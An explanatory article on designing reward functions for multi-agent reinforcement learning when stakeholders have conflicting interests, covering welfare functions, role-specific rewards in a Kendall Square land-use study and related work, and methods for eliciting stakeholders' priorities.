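# Designing Reward Functions for Stakeholders with Conflicting Interests in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

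## Stakeholders, agents and rewards: what has to be decided

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, each learn by trial and error to collect reward in a shared environment. Researchers apply it to traffic control, robotics, electricity markets and games, and also to decisions in which the agents represent groups of people who want different things, such as residents, developers and planners who disagree over land use. The person who decides what earns reward also decides how much each group's interests count, even if nobody raises the question.

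Here, a stakeholder is a person or group whose interests the system should serve, whether or not an agent acts for them. An agent is a learner that observes, acts and trains on a reward.

### Returns and the Markov game

In the simplest case one agent acts alone. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward; the environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less:

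return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps adds about 1.2 to the return if γ is 0.9 and about 8.2 if γ is 0.99. A developer with a loan to repay and a resident who wants mature trees may well need different discount factors. The usual model has a single γ, but the mathematics doesn't require this, as Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) note in their survey, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*.

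The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and one reward function per agent. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Agent i's reward function, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′), depends on the current state s, all the agents' actions and the next state s′. One agent's actions can therefore reduce another's reward, and because all the agents are learning at once, the best policy for each keeps changing.

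A set of policies, one for each agent, gives each agent an expected return. With only one agent, policies are easy to rank, because a higher return is better. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) points out that this ranking doesn't work for a group, because a gain for one agent may be a loss for another. Somebody therefore has to define success for the system as a whole.

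### Who acts for whom

A Markov game includes agents and rewards but not people, so the designer has to decide how the stakeholders relate to both. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies the simplest arrangement, in which each person delegates all decisions to exactly one machine. In its example, two driverless cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. Control fails if a car takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the sea view. If both cars follow their passengers' wishes but end up in the same traffic jam, cooperation fails even though control succeeds.

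Sourbut and colleagues chose the one-to-one arrangement to simplify the analysis, and they leave looser ones to future work. Real projects often have looser arrangements, in which one agent may serve many stakeholders. A single "resident" agent, for example, might represent thousands of households, both tenants and owners. Whoever writes its reward settles the disagreements among those households before any other group is considered.

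Many agents may also serve one stakeholder, as when a company runs a fleet of delivery robots. If three agents represent developers and one represents residents, summing over agents rather than stakeholders counts the developers' interests three times instead of once.

Some stakeholders, such as future residents or people who live downstream of a building site, have no agent. Their interests affect training only if somebody writes them into another agent's reward or into the measure of overall success. Rădulescu and colleagues give a traffic example in which the measure covers pollution as well as vehicles' waiting times, so it includes the interests of people who breathe the air but have no vehicle representing them. Whether anyone thinks to include such people depends on who takes part in the design. *Fair Agents* (2026), a paper on personalisation systems, points out that development teams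 often control the design and that their values may differ from those of other people the system affects. It also finds that researchers have paid little attention to how to elicit and check stakeholders' values.

### Team, individual and mixed-motive rewards

A team reward gives every agent the same signal, while individual rewards give each agent its own. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents that gather resources. Under a team reward, both agents gain whenever either picks something up and lose a little at each step, so the best plan is to divide the ground and finish quickly. If each agent is rewarded only for what it collects, it may do better by rushing for the resource nearest the other agent and leaving those closer to itself for later, even though the whole job takes longer.

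In practice, team rewards make it hard to tell which agent's actions earned the reward. If one agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another, both receive a positive reward, and the learning algorithm may strengthen the bad move along with the good one. This difficulty, called the credit assignment problem, grows with the number of agents.

A more basic objection to a shared reward, when stakeholders conflict, comes from *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), which argues that a shared objective removes the tension that makes cooperation a problem. The stakeholders' interests still conflict, but that conflict now has to be dealt with when someone writes the single reward. The agents' later cooperation is therefore no evidence that residents and developers agree.

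At the opposite extreme, in a fully competitive game, the rewards add up to a constant, so one agent's gain is always another's loss. Most dealings between stakeholders fall between these extremes and are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) gives supply chains, joint ventures and research consortia as examples.

### Whose utility judges the outcome

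The specification must cover how each agent values its reward as well as who receives which reward. Rădulescu and colleagues treat each agent's reward as a list of numbers, one per objective, and add a utility function that turns the list into a single number. In their example, each friend in a group sends an agent to help choose a joint holiday. Once the agents have settled on a hotel, the price, distance to the beach, hours of sun and number of nearby museums are the same for everyone, so in that sense the friends receive a team reward. They can still disagree, because one cares mostly about price and another about museums.

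The survey therefore crosses two questions: whether agents receive team or individual rewards, and whose utility judges the result.

| | Team utility (one common interest) | Social choice (a welfare function over all utilities) | Individual utility (each agent pursues its own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Agents of one company or one football team | Road maintenance, where a government weighs delays against costs | Friends who choose one holiday |
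| Individual reward | Omitted as unrealistic | An auction that should also be fair to the bidders | Commuters who pay their own fares |

The commuters illustrate the bottom right-hand cell. In the survey's numbers, a taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, a train costs 5 and takes 30, and two people who share a taxi pay 10 each. If a hurried commuter values a unit of time at 1 and a thrifty one values it at 0.2, the hurried commuter's combined burden of money and time is 20 in a shared taxi, 30 in a taxi alone and 35 on the train. The thrifty commuter's is 12, 22 and 11. The thrifty commuter therefore takes the train, which is better than sharing a taxi by 1, and the hurried commuter rides alone and is worse off by 10. A designer who adopted social choice and minimised the total burden would put both in the taxi, because their combined burden would be 32 instead of 41.

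Individual rewards also make it harder to discard bad policies. Agents with a team reward all receive the same reward vector, so they agree about which policies are worse than others on every objective. When each agent has its own reward vector, a policy that is worse on every objective for one agent may be the best available for another.

Rădulescu and colleagues leave one cell empty because agents with different rewards end up with different utilities even if they share a utility function. In *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity*, Li, Luo and colleagues nevertheless place an existing training method in that cell. The disagreement seems to be partly about terminology. Separate rewards can be merged into one common target, but choosing the rule for merging them is a social-choice question. Li and colleagues regard individual utility as the setting closest to most real cases,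 and as unsolved in general. Their own method covers cases where an agent's priorities follow from what it observes.

When stakeholders truly disagree, the designer cannot use the team-utility column. The designer can instead adopt a welfare function, or let each agent pursue its own interest and study the results.

### Comparing outcomes

A welfare function is a formula that turns the list of stakeholders' returns into one number to maximise. Three simple ones recur throughout the literature, within much larger families. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the returns, the Nash rule their product and the maximin rule the smallest of them. Suppose training has produced three candidate policies for three stakeholders, with returns on a scale that everyone accepts:

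| Policy | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| Q | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 144 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

P has the largest sum, Q the largest product and R the largest minimum. The stakeholders and policies are the same under all three rules, so the choice of rule alone determines who does well. The product favours balanced returns but does not always select them. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents with returns of 10 and 1, which have a larger product than returns of 3 and 3.

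A project can adopt a rule for combining stakeholders' rewards without stating it. Gao (2025), in *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design*, trained agents on a city-building board game whose players range from altruistic to interest-driven, and treated a higher total reward across the players as the better outcome, which is the utilitarian rule. In a simulation of the Tatsumi district of Tokyo, the trained agents reached a mean total score of 452.1, against 357.3 for random play. Flood resistance and greenery improved while vitality and density fell, but the total score doesn't show which player bore that loss.

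Some comparisons need no welfare function. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. Both Q and R would dominate a policy with returns of 4, 4 and 3. None of P, Q and R dominates another, so choosing among them requires a rule.

An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Self-interested learners may settle at one even when its outcome is poor. In the two-car example, the motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. A car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they tossed a coin each day to decide which one takes the beach road, each would average 4. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-dominated, although each car serves its own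 objective faithfully. Sourbut and colleagues proved that the loss can be far greater, because perfectly obedient and competent agents can have a single equilibrium that loses almost the entire range between the worst and the best conceivable average payoff.

The designer also has to decide whether to apply the rule before or after averaging rewards over episodes. In the coin-toss example, each car averages 4, so the smaller of the two averages is 4. But on any given day one car gets 6 and the other gets 2, so the average of the daily minimum is 2. Rădulescu and colleagues advise applying the rule to the averages when people care about many repetitions, and to single episodes when each one matters by itself. Both methods give the same answer for the sum, but they may differ for the product and the minimum.

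The disagreement point lists what each stakeholder would get if the parties adopted no joint policy. For the two cars, it might be 3 each. Stakeholders have little reason to accept less than this, and the full Nash rule multiplies their gains over the disagreement point. The product column in the table assumes that point is zero for everyone. Suppose instead that stakeholder 3 could secure 2.8 alone, while the others would still get nothing. P is then ruled out because it gives stakeholder 3 only 1. Q's product becomes 8 × 6 × 0.2 = 9.6 and R's becomes 4 × 4 × 1.2 = 19.2, so the Nash rule now selects R. A stakeholder with a good alternative gets a better deal, which the designer may or may not consider fair.

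### The decisions in order

A designer who trains agents for stakeholders with conflicting interests has to settle the following questions, roughly in this order. If the last step gives a bad result, the designer often has to go back to an earlier one.

1. Who are the stakeholders, and which of them have an agent?
2. What does each agent earn reward for, and how heavily does it discount the future?
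3. How do the stakeholders' returns go onto a common scale? Multiplying one group's reward by ten leaves that group's preferences unchanged but can change which policy has the largest sum.
4. Which welfare function combines the returns? If no common scale is credible, can the stakeholders vote over candidate policies instead?
5. How much weight does each agent's own reward give to the returns of the others?
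6. Which agents share a policy, meaning one set of network weights?
7. Should the designer alter the agents' interests at all, or leave them alone and change the incentives through payments or binding agreements?
8. What test would reveal that the trained agents have reached an outcome no stakeholder wants?

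## Writing a reward for each role: a land-use case

After choosing which stakeholders have an agent, a designer has to decide what to reward each agent for. One approach is a role-specific reward, a reward function shared by all agents that represent the same kind of stakeholder. *AI Agent as Urban Planner* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example small enough to check by hand. In the study, residents, developers and planners vote on land use in Kendall Square, a district of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where technology firms are close to low-density housing, power plants and vacant land.

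### Five groups vote on a district

Qian and colleagues took 749 parcels from the city's open data and linked each one to its four nearest neighbours. The parcels they selected for conversion were open plots, vacant property, and ageing facilities such as parking buildings and factories. The agents vote for one of five uses for each selected parcel, and the result becomes the parcel's new use.

The agents represent planners, developers, and low-, middle- and high-income residents. Residents in the same income bracket can share a policy. Planners and developers observe the whole district, while each resident observes only the parcels within a 15-minute walk, or about 1,250 metres.

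Each group's preferences come from a matrix of expected benefits, in which 0 means no benefit, 0.5 a moderate benefit and 1 the greatest benefit:

| Group | Residential | Office | Green space | Commercial | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-income residents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle-income residents | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
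| High-income residents | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | **4** | **3.5** | **4.5** | **3** | **3** |

Green space has the largest sum, and no group scores it below 0.5. The scores don't depend on a parcel's location or surroundings, so a designer who used only these sums would turn every selected parcel into green space, which the other parts of the reward have to prevent.

The developers' row contains only ones, so their self-interest score is 1 whichever use wins. Removing that row would lower every sum by 1 and leave the ranking unchanged. Qian and colleagues suggest that a developer agent might earn reward for profitability, but their formulas include no measure of profit.

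Deleting the other rows one at a time shows which groups change the result. Green space still wins without the planners, the middle-income residents or the high-income residents, but without the low-income residents, residential use wins by 4 to 3.5. The full result depends on the 0 that low-income residents give to residential use. If that score were 0.5, residential use and green space would tie at 4.5, and if it were 1, residential use would win with 5. Qian and colleagues do not report where the scores came from, so the 0 might reflect a fear that new housing would be too expensive for these residents, or it might be a guess.

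The result also depends on how many times each group counts. If high-income residents count twice, residential use and green space tie at 5. If they count three times, residential use wins 6 to 5.5. Summing over agents instead of groups could therefore change the winner even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

A vote can also give a different result from a sum. If each agent votes for a use with the highest score in its row, the planners have three uses tied for first, the developers five and each resident group two. Breaking ties by the table's order would give residential use four of the five votes. Breaking them at random would give residential use and green space about 1.5 votes each on average. The result would therefore depend on the tie-breaking rule, which Qian and colleagues do not state.

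### Four terms in one reward

The matrix supplies only one part of what the agents learn from. The full reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

r = β₁·self + β₂·local + β₃·global + β₄·equity

The β weights set how much each term counts.

**Self.** This term is the agent's own score in the matrix for the land use in question.

**Local.** Qian and colleagues intend this term to reflect an agent's surroundings and to reduce its reward for repeating a request that has already succeeded. They describe halving the reward each time, but their formula is local = n × self, where n is the number of times the preference has already received consideration. For a use that the agent scores at 1, halving would give 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on successive occasions, whereas the formula gives 1, 2 and 3. The formula therefore encourages the agent to keep asking for the same thing.

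The formula also counts self-interest twice. Combining the two terms gives (β₁ + β₂n) × self. If all four weights are 0.25, self-interest has a total weight of 1 when n = 3, rather than the apparent 0.25.

**Global.** This term adds a density measure to a diversity measure. Qian and colleagues write that density should reward a use the district needs, such as housing. Their formula instead adds up the densities of all the land uses. Every parcel has some use, so that total is the same for every plan and cannot favour one over another. Diversity is the Shannon index, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

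diversity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the five land uses. The index is 0 if one use covers everything, 0.69 if two uses have half each, and 1.61 if all five have equal shares. The index is the part of the reward that discourages an all-green district.

**Equity.** This term compares how many of each group's decisions win acceptance:

equity = −[standard deviation of (low, middle, high) + |professionals − residents|]

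Suppose that 10 decisions by low-income residents are accepted, along with 20 by middle-income residents, 30 by high-income residents, and 40 by planners and developers together. The standard deviation across the three resident groups is 8.2, and the gap between the residents' total of 60 and the professionals' 40 is 20, so the term is −28.2. It would reach its best value, 0, if each resident group had 20 acceptances and the professionals had 60. Even then, planners and developers would average 30 each, 1.5 times as many as each income group.

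An accepted vote is also a poor measure of benefit. An agent can get more of its votes accepted by voting for whatever land use the others seem likely to choose, even if its own group gains nothing from it.

Only the self and local terms contain a group's own preferences. For developers, neither term distinguishes one land use from another. The developer agent learns from the district-wide terms and from how often its requests succeed, so it behaves more like an additional planner than a developer.

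### What training produced

Qian and colleagues compared voting by trained agents with five alternatives. In three of them, a central planner decided at random, greedily or after training. In the other two, the five groups voted at random or greedily. Each greedy agent chooses whatever benefits it most. In the results, sustainability means the density of green and commercial space. The equity column shows the size of the penalty, so lower is better.

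| Method | Global reward | Equity penalty | Sustainability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original land use | – | – | 0.112 | 0.416 |
| Random central planner | 0.958 | 36,084 | 0.191 | 0.401 |
| Random voting | 0.942 | 38,697 | 0.155 | 0.406 |
| Greedy central planner | 0.965 | 42,117 | 0.170 | 0.404 |
| Greedy voting | 0.962 | 35,328 | 0.168 | 0.404 |
| Trained central planner | 1.018 | 40,532 | 0.112 | 0.419 |
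| Trained voting | 1.019 | 34,775 | 0.299 | 0.449 |

Trained voting and the trained central planner earn practically the same global reward. Trained voting has a 14% lower equity penalty, but greedy voting, which involves no training, achieves about 90% of that reduction. Training improves on greedy voting by only 554 points, or 1.6%. The two random methods differ by 2,613 points, and Qian and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so the 554-point improvement could be due to chance.

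Trained voting raised sustainability by 167%, but a central planner choosing at random achieved 42% of that gain, with an increase from 0.112 to 0.191. Many of the selected parcels were car parks, factories or vacant land, so converting them to almost any mixture of uses would add some green or commercial space. The rest of the gain is still large, and trained voting also has the highest diversity.

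Qian and colleagues also claim in the abstract that satisfaction improved across demographic groups, but they did not measure any group's satisfaction. They could have made a simple estimate from their matrix. If a plan turned 60 of 100 parcels into green space and 40 into commercial space, the average score would be 1 for developers, 0.8 for planners and for middle-income residents, 0.7 for high-income residents and 0.6 for low-income residents. Such a breakdown would have been informative because the trained agents put commercial uses on vacant sites in the northern residential area. Qian and colleagues present this as better access to amenities, although their matrix gives low-income residents a score of 0 for commercial use.

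### Problems with the units and formulas

The equity penalty is about 34,000 times as large as the global reward. With equal β weights, a 1% change in the penalty would be more than 300 times as large as the entire global reward, so the agents would in effect learn from equity alone. To give the two terms similar influence, β₄ would have to be tens of thousands of times smaller than β₃. Qian and colleagues do not report the weights or how they chose them, so readers cannot tell which term drove the result. Normalising the terms before weighting them would make the weights easier to interpret.

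The size of the penalty is hard to explain. Five representatives voting once on each of the 749 parcels would cast only 3,745 votes, so a penalty near 35,000 must either accumulate over many rounds or involve many more agents.

The density results don't match the density formula either. If the density term is constant, subtracting diversity from the global reward should leave the same number for every method, but it leaves 0.570 for trained voting and 0.599 for the trained central planner. The program may have counted only certain land uses, as the written description suggests, but Qian and colleagues don't list those uses.

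The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The equity term is negative in the formula but positive in the results. The text gives global rewards of 0.018 and 0.019, while the table has 1.018 and 1.019, and the text labels the matrix entry in the third row and fourth column as EM₂₄. These look like typos. The missing weights and the contradictory local term are more serious because another team could not rebuild the experiment from the published description.

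### How later studies distinguish roles

Gao, a co-author of the Kendall Square study, filled some of these gaps in the later board-game work on Tatsumi. The reward combines an agent's own money and reputation with shared scores for the map. On the smaller boards, the altruistic player weights its own resources at 0.2 and the shared score at 0.8, the balanced player weights each at 0.5, and the interest-driven player weights them at 0.8 and 0.2. The Tatsumi version separates urban development from resilience and adds a player that puts a weight of 0.6 on resilience. Gao also repeated training with five random seeds on the 8 × 8 board and three for Tatsumi. The players differ in temperament, but they do not represent residents, developers or other occupations.

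Gao observed that agents with more weight on self-interest tended to get higher returns. Gao suggests this may be because personal and shared rewards are aligned, or because the game has too little competition. A third possibility is that the weights themselves change the measured return. An agent that collects 100 points of its own resources and 50 points of shared score has a return of 60 under the altruistic weights and 90 under the interest-driven weights, even though its behaviour is the same.

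*Margin Play* (Leitão Filho, Lima and colleagues, 2026) went much further in giving each role its own formula. Its simulation of offshore oil drilling in Brazil has six agents: the state government of Maranhão, the federal government, the oil company Petrobras, the petroleum regulator, the environmental regulator and local communities. The paper bases the rewards on each institution's mandate. For example, the company's reward is its profit after costs and risks, while the largest weight in the environmental regulator's reward, 0.55, is on a penalty for growth in environmental liability, the model's measure of accumulated damage.

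Reporting the agents' returns separately reveals a loss that a single total would hide. In a scenario that combines higher royalties with five other reforms, overall welfare rises by 17.5% and the communities' return by 21.3%, but Petrobras's average return ends slightly below zero, at −0.19. If Petrobras could get zero by staying out, its disagreement point would be better than this outcome, and it would have no reason to take part.

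The same study shows that a term's weight can be a poor guide to its influence. State revenue has a weight of only 0.10 in the petroleum regulator's reward, against 0.45 for operational safety, but it varies over a much larger range. With high oil prices and production, the regulator's return rises from 7.5 in the reference scenario to 145.9, even though environmental liability doubles from 0.076 to 0.152. The communities' return barely changes, from 3.08 to 3.20. If the six returns were added together, the regulator's revenue would outweigh everyone else's interests.

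Even when scores share a common scale, publishing only their average can hide which stakeholder loses. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a single planning agent for communities in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. It scored services, ecology, economy and equity from 0 to 1, weighted them equally and averaged the results of five tests. It also used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rate each plan in the roles of residents, developers and government officials, instead of asking real people in those roles. In Beijing, average satisfaction was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for the existing layout. That average could mean that all three parties were equally satisfied, or that two gave a score of 1 and the third gave 0.22.

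Hospital teams pose a different problem, because their members share a goal but have different skills. Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, gave three simulated health workers one team reward, minus a fairness penalty:

reward = team reward − λ[α × workload imbalance + (1 − α) × skill mismatch]

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between workload imbalance and skill mismatch. Workload imbalance is the Gini index of tasks per worker, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does the same number of tasks. Skill mismatch compares the skill of the workers who did the tasks with that of the best available worker for each task. Suppose three workers do 6, 3 and 3 tasks, and their skill totals 9 where the best assignment would total 12. The imbalance is 0.17 and the mismatch is 0.25.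 With α at 0.7, the combined penalty is 0.19 before multiplication by λ.

The results do not show that the skill term helps where skills differ. At λ = 1, teams with equal skills succeeded in 25% of trials with α = 0.7 and 12% with α = 0, while specialised teams succeeded in 7% and 10%, respectively. At λ = 4, a simpler existing method reached 43%, against 11% for the new penalty, but the simpler method's standard deviation across four training runs was 44 percentage points. By the formula, α = 0 leaves only skill mismatch, but Ekpo and colleagues label it "Workload" in their results, so it is unclear which kind of fairness their comparison tested.

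Other projects use role rewards to divide up work. In *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026), a study of an industrial power system, each agent's reward follows its physical job. The production agent's reward is profit minus costs, such as the cost of straining the grid, while one storage agent manages slower changes in power and another smooths changes from minute to minute. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) similarly allows a separate reward function for each role in a team of language models, with optional terms for the quality of the whole result. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), Masters, Vellanki and colleagues define separate rewards for a manager and its workers but do not train agents on them. They note that, with separate rewards, a worker may put its own tasks ahead of the overall goal.

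Agents can divide labour without separate rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained every agent in a language-model system on one collective reward and let the agents learn their roles. This can work when everyone wants the same result and only the roles are undecided. When stakeholders disagree about the result, as in Kendall Square, whoever writes the collective reward still has to resolve the disagreement.

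### Testing whether a role matters

Designers can find many faults in a reward function before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposed eight simple checks and found recurring problems when it applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. Role-specific rewards need further checks, beginning with whether each role can change the outcome.

The designer can test on paper whether a group's preferences affect the outcome by deleting them, doubling them or replacing them with opposite ones, and then recalculating the winner. A row of identical scores, like the developers' row in Kendall Square, fails this test. A group with varied preferences may also never change the winner. A small minority may reasonably lose every vote, but the designer should know that a group has no effect on the outcome before describing it as represented.

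A similar test after training changes only the reward. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) provides a template. Its experiment used a StarCraft combat game in which teams of five units shared one policy. Each unit earned reward in proportion to the damage it caused in one condition, and received the team average in the other. The experiment also varied whether a unit could observe its own type, and each combination was trained three times.

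When types were visible, individual rewards gave a win rate of 48%, compared with 39% for the shared reward, and the units' actions differed more from one another. When types were hidden, the win rates were 39% and 24%, respectively. These differences suggest that the reward affected behaviour, but there were only three runs per condition and some of the ranges overlap.

The researchers then tried to identify each unit's type from the network's internal activity. When the network received the type as input, they succeeded about equally often under individual rewards (73%) and shared rewards (75%). Hiding the type reduced both figures to 49%, compared with 33% for guessing. The network's activity therefore mostly reflected its input. A difference between a "developer" agent's network and a "resident" agent's doesn't show that the developer's reward has any effect. A better test is to retrain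 with a different developer reward, over several random seeds, and see whether the land-use plan changes.

### Counting each interest once

Expanding the reward formula is a quick way to find repeated interests, as with the self and local terms in Kendall Square. Repetition can be less obvious when the terms have different names. For example, separate rewards for parks, clean air and residents' health may all rise because of the same trees.

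*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a systematic way to remove such overlaps. The designer first asks why each objective matters. In the paper's driving example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, so trip duration can replace them. The designer then draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others. A measurement needs no reward term if the reward already covers all its direct causes. Given a cost for each measurement, an algorithm can find the sufficient set with the lowest total cost. The method depends on a correct causal diagram, which may be difficult to obtain for a city. Shi and Knox set the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes instead of using trial and error.

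In *Margin Play*, environmental harm appears directly in the rewards of four roles: both regulators, the communities and the federal government. This repetition makes sense if the purpose is to predict how institutions with overlapping mandates will behave. But if a designer judged a policy by adding up the six returns, the same harm would count four times. The measure used to judge a simulation's result may therefore need different terms from the rewards used to run it.

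### Keeping interests apart from equity

The Kendall Square reward combines what a group wants with a correction for unequal treatment. If five agents receive the same equity term and the designer adds up their rewards, the designer counts that term five times. Combining the two also makes it hard to tell whether a group's return rose because it received more of what it wanted or because the votes became more evenly divided.

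Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives a theoretical argument for separating the two. Suppose each person's utility is the sum of a part about their own outcome and a part about other people's, and society follows a person's preference whenever a choice affects only that person. Mori proves that if social welfare also follows the standard rules for choices under risk, it must be a weighted sum of the own-outcome parts. Concern for others can influence the weights but cannot enter the sum directly. An older objection, which Mori attributes to Milgrom, is that including such concern would count the other person's consumption twice.

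Mori points out that people who want concern for others to count fully can treat the theorem as an argument against the condition behind it. The condition is also less compelling in land use, where a new park or office block usually affects several groups at once. It is still sound practice to record each group's own return first and apply any equity rule afterwards, where everyone can see it.

*SocioVerse2* (2026) follows this pattern in a simulation of drug procurement. The government agent maximises social welfare, each company its own profit, and the medical institutions their own utility. The researchers save several versions of the policies during training, then choose among them by comparing first the lowest of the three normalised results, and then the mean and the sum. This fairness rule applies only to the selection of the final version, so the company agents keep their commercial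 interests throughout.

Separating the two also allows the designer to judge fairness over a whole episode. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) criticises many fairness bonuses, including role-based ones, because they depend on the particular environment and reward fair behaviour at each moment. Suppose low-income residents gain 10 in the first year and nothing in the second, while high-income residents gain nothing and then 10. The gains are unequal each year, but both groups gain 10 in total. A yearly equity penalty would discourage this turn-taking, even if both groups preferred it to a compromise every year.

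Better weights cannot fix every reward that combines several aims. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes how each term in a weighted sum can add to the reward even when the main task fails. In one of its runs, the reward was 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A land-use reward has the same weakness. Suppose self-interest and diversity each have a weight of 0.25, and the other terms are equal. A plan that gives a group nothing but has a diversity index of 1.6 adds 0.40 to its agent's reward. A plan that gives the group its full benefit of 1, with a diversity index of 0.5, adds only 0.375, so the agent will choose the plan that gives its group nothing. Changing the weights could reverse this ranking but still leave the same problem with other plans. A more reliable solution is to change the form of the reward, for instance by giving the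 diversity bonus only when the group's own benefit reaches a set minimum.

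## Measuring priorities on a common scale

The scores behind the Kendall Square rewards had no stated source. A designer can obtain such scores by asking stakeholders to rate outcomes or compare them in pairs, or by inferring their interests from what they do. Any of these methods can describe one stakeholder's priorities fairly well, but none shows whether one stakeholder's gain is larger than another's loss, so the designer has to make that comparison separately.

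### Scores and comparisons

Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, give each stakeholder a reward function that scores every combination of situation, action and outcome from 0 to 1. A stakeholder needs to score only a sample of the combinations, because a model trained on those scores estimates the rest. A second model predicts how likely each outcome is. Together they give the stakeholder's expected reward for an action:

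expected reward = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × score)

In the lending example, the possible actions are granting a loan, granting a smaller one or refusing, and the borrower may repay all, part or none of it. Suppose a bank scores a granted loan at 1 for full repayment, 0.4 for partial repayment and 0 for none, and the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The bank's expected reward for granting the loan is 0.78. The applicant and the regulator have their own scores, and a rule such as maximin determines which action is taken.

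Vineis and colleagues tested the method on public loan records and on data from a study of infant home visits. Strategies that served one party, or only predicted outcomes, tended to be accurate but did worse on fairness. In the loan case, performance and fairness conflicted more when the scores were more self-interested. Better predictions did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared, so the scores deserve at least as much care as the predictions. However, the researchers wrote the scores themselves, using rules of thumb with some random noise, and assumed that real stakeholders would report honestly.

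Many people find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to put a number on each. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, used such choices to study how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Participants compared two sets of results for the whole system, whereas earlier studies often asked which of two patients should have priority. One option might offer more years of life per donor and better survival on the waiting list, but fewer transplants for patients from poor areas. Participants could choose either option or say it was too close to call.

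The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of six objectives. If someone prefers option A to option B, the method treats any set of weights that gives B the higher total as implausible. The first phase asks up to 30 questions, each of which splits the remaining plausible weights roughly in half. The second phase compares candidate outcomes until it has found the weights to a chosen accuracy. The weighted-sum assumption matters because Zilberstein and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary preferences, finding the best outcome can require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

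The 26 participants who finished answered about 40 questions each, with a range from 17 to 74. Their average weights were:

| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
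| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter travel distance for the heart | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The learned weights correctly predicted 75.8% of each person's answers to ten further questions, or 80.0% when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. They were also more accurate than three language models that had access to participants' written explanations.

Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on the average weights. In a simulation with patient records from 2019, this policy achieved 95% of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current system. A simpler policy, which ignored the weights and gave each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life, reached 92%. It therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement without using anyone's views on the other five objectives.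 The participants also came from academic communities, so their priorities may differ from those of patients and surgeons.

An average can conceal disagreement. The weight for patients who are hard to match has a standard deviation larger than its mean, which suggests that people disagreed about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, preserve such differences by clustering people according to their priorities. They assume that people roughly agree about what a value such as safety means but disagree about its importance. Their method learns one reward function per value for the whole society, a set of weights for each cluster, and a policy for each set of weights.

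The method collects two kinds of comparison. Each person indicates which of two courses of action is better on a single objective, such as safety, and which is better overall. An algorithm assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best reproduce their overall choices, adjusts the weights and reward functions, and repeats. During training, the method also collects comparisons of what the current policies do.

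In a simulated fire rescue with 15 artificial people and five sets of priorities, a version of the method without those later questions matched 91.5% of people's comparisons but produced useless policies. The full method matched 96.8%, usually with four clusters, and its policies came close to the best available trade-offs. A reward function can therefore predict people's choices between recorded examples and still produce poor policies when used for training.

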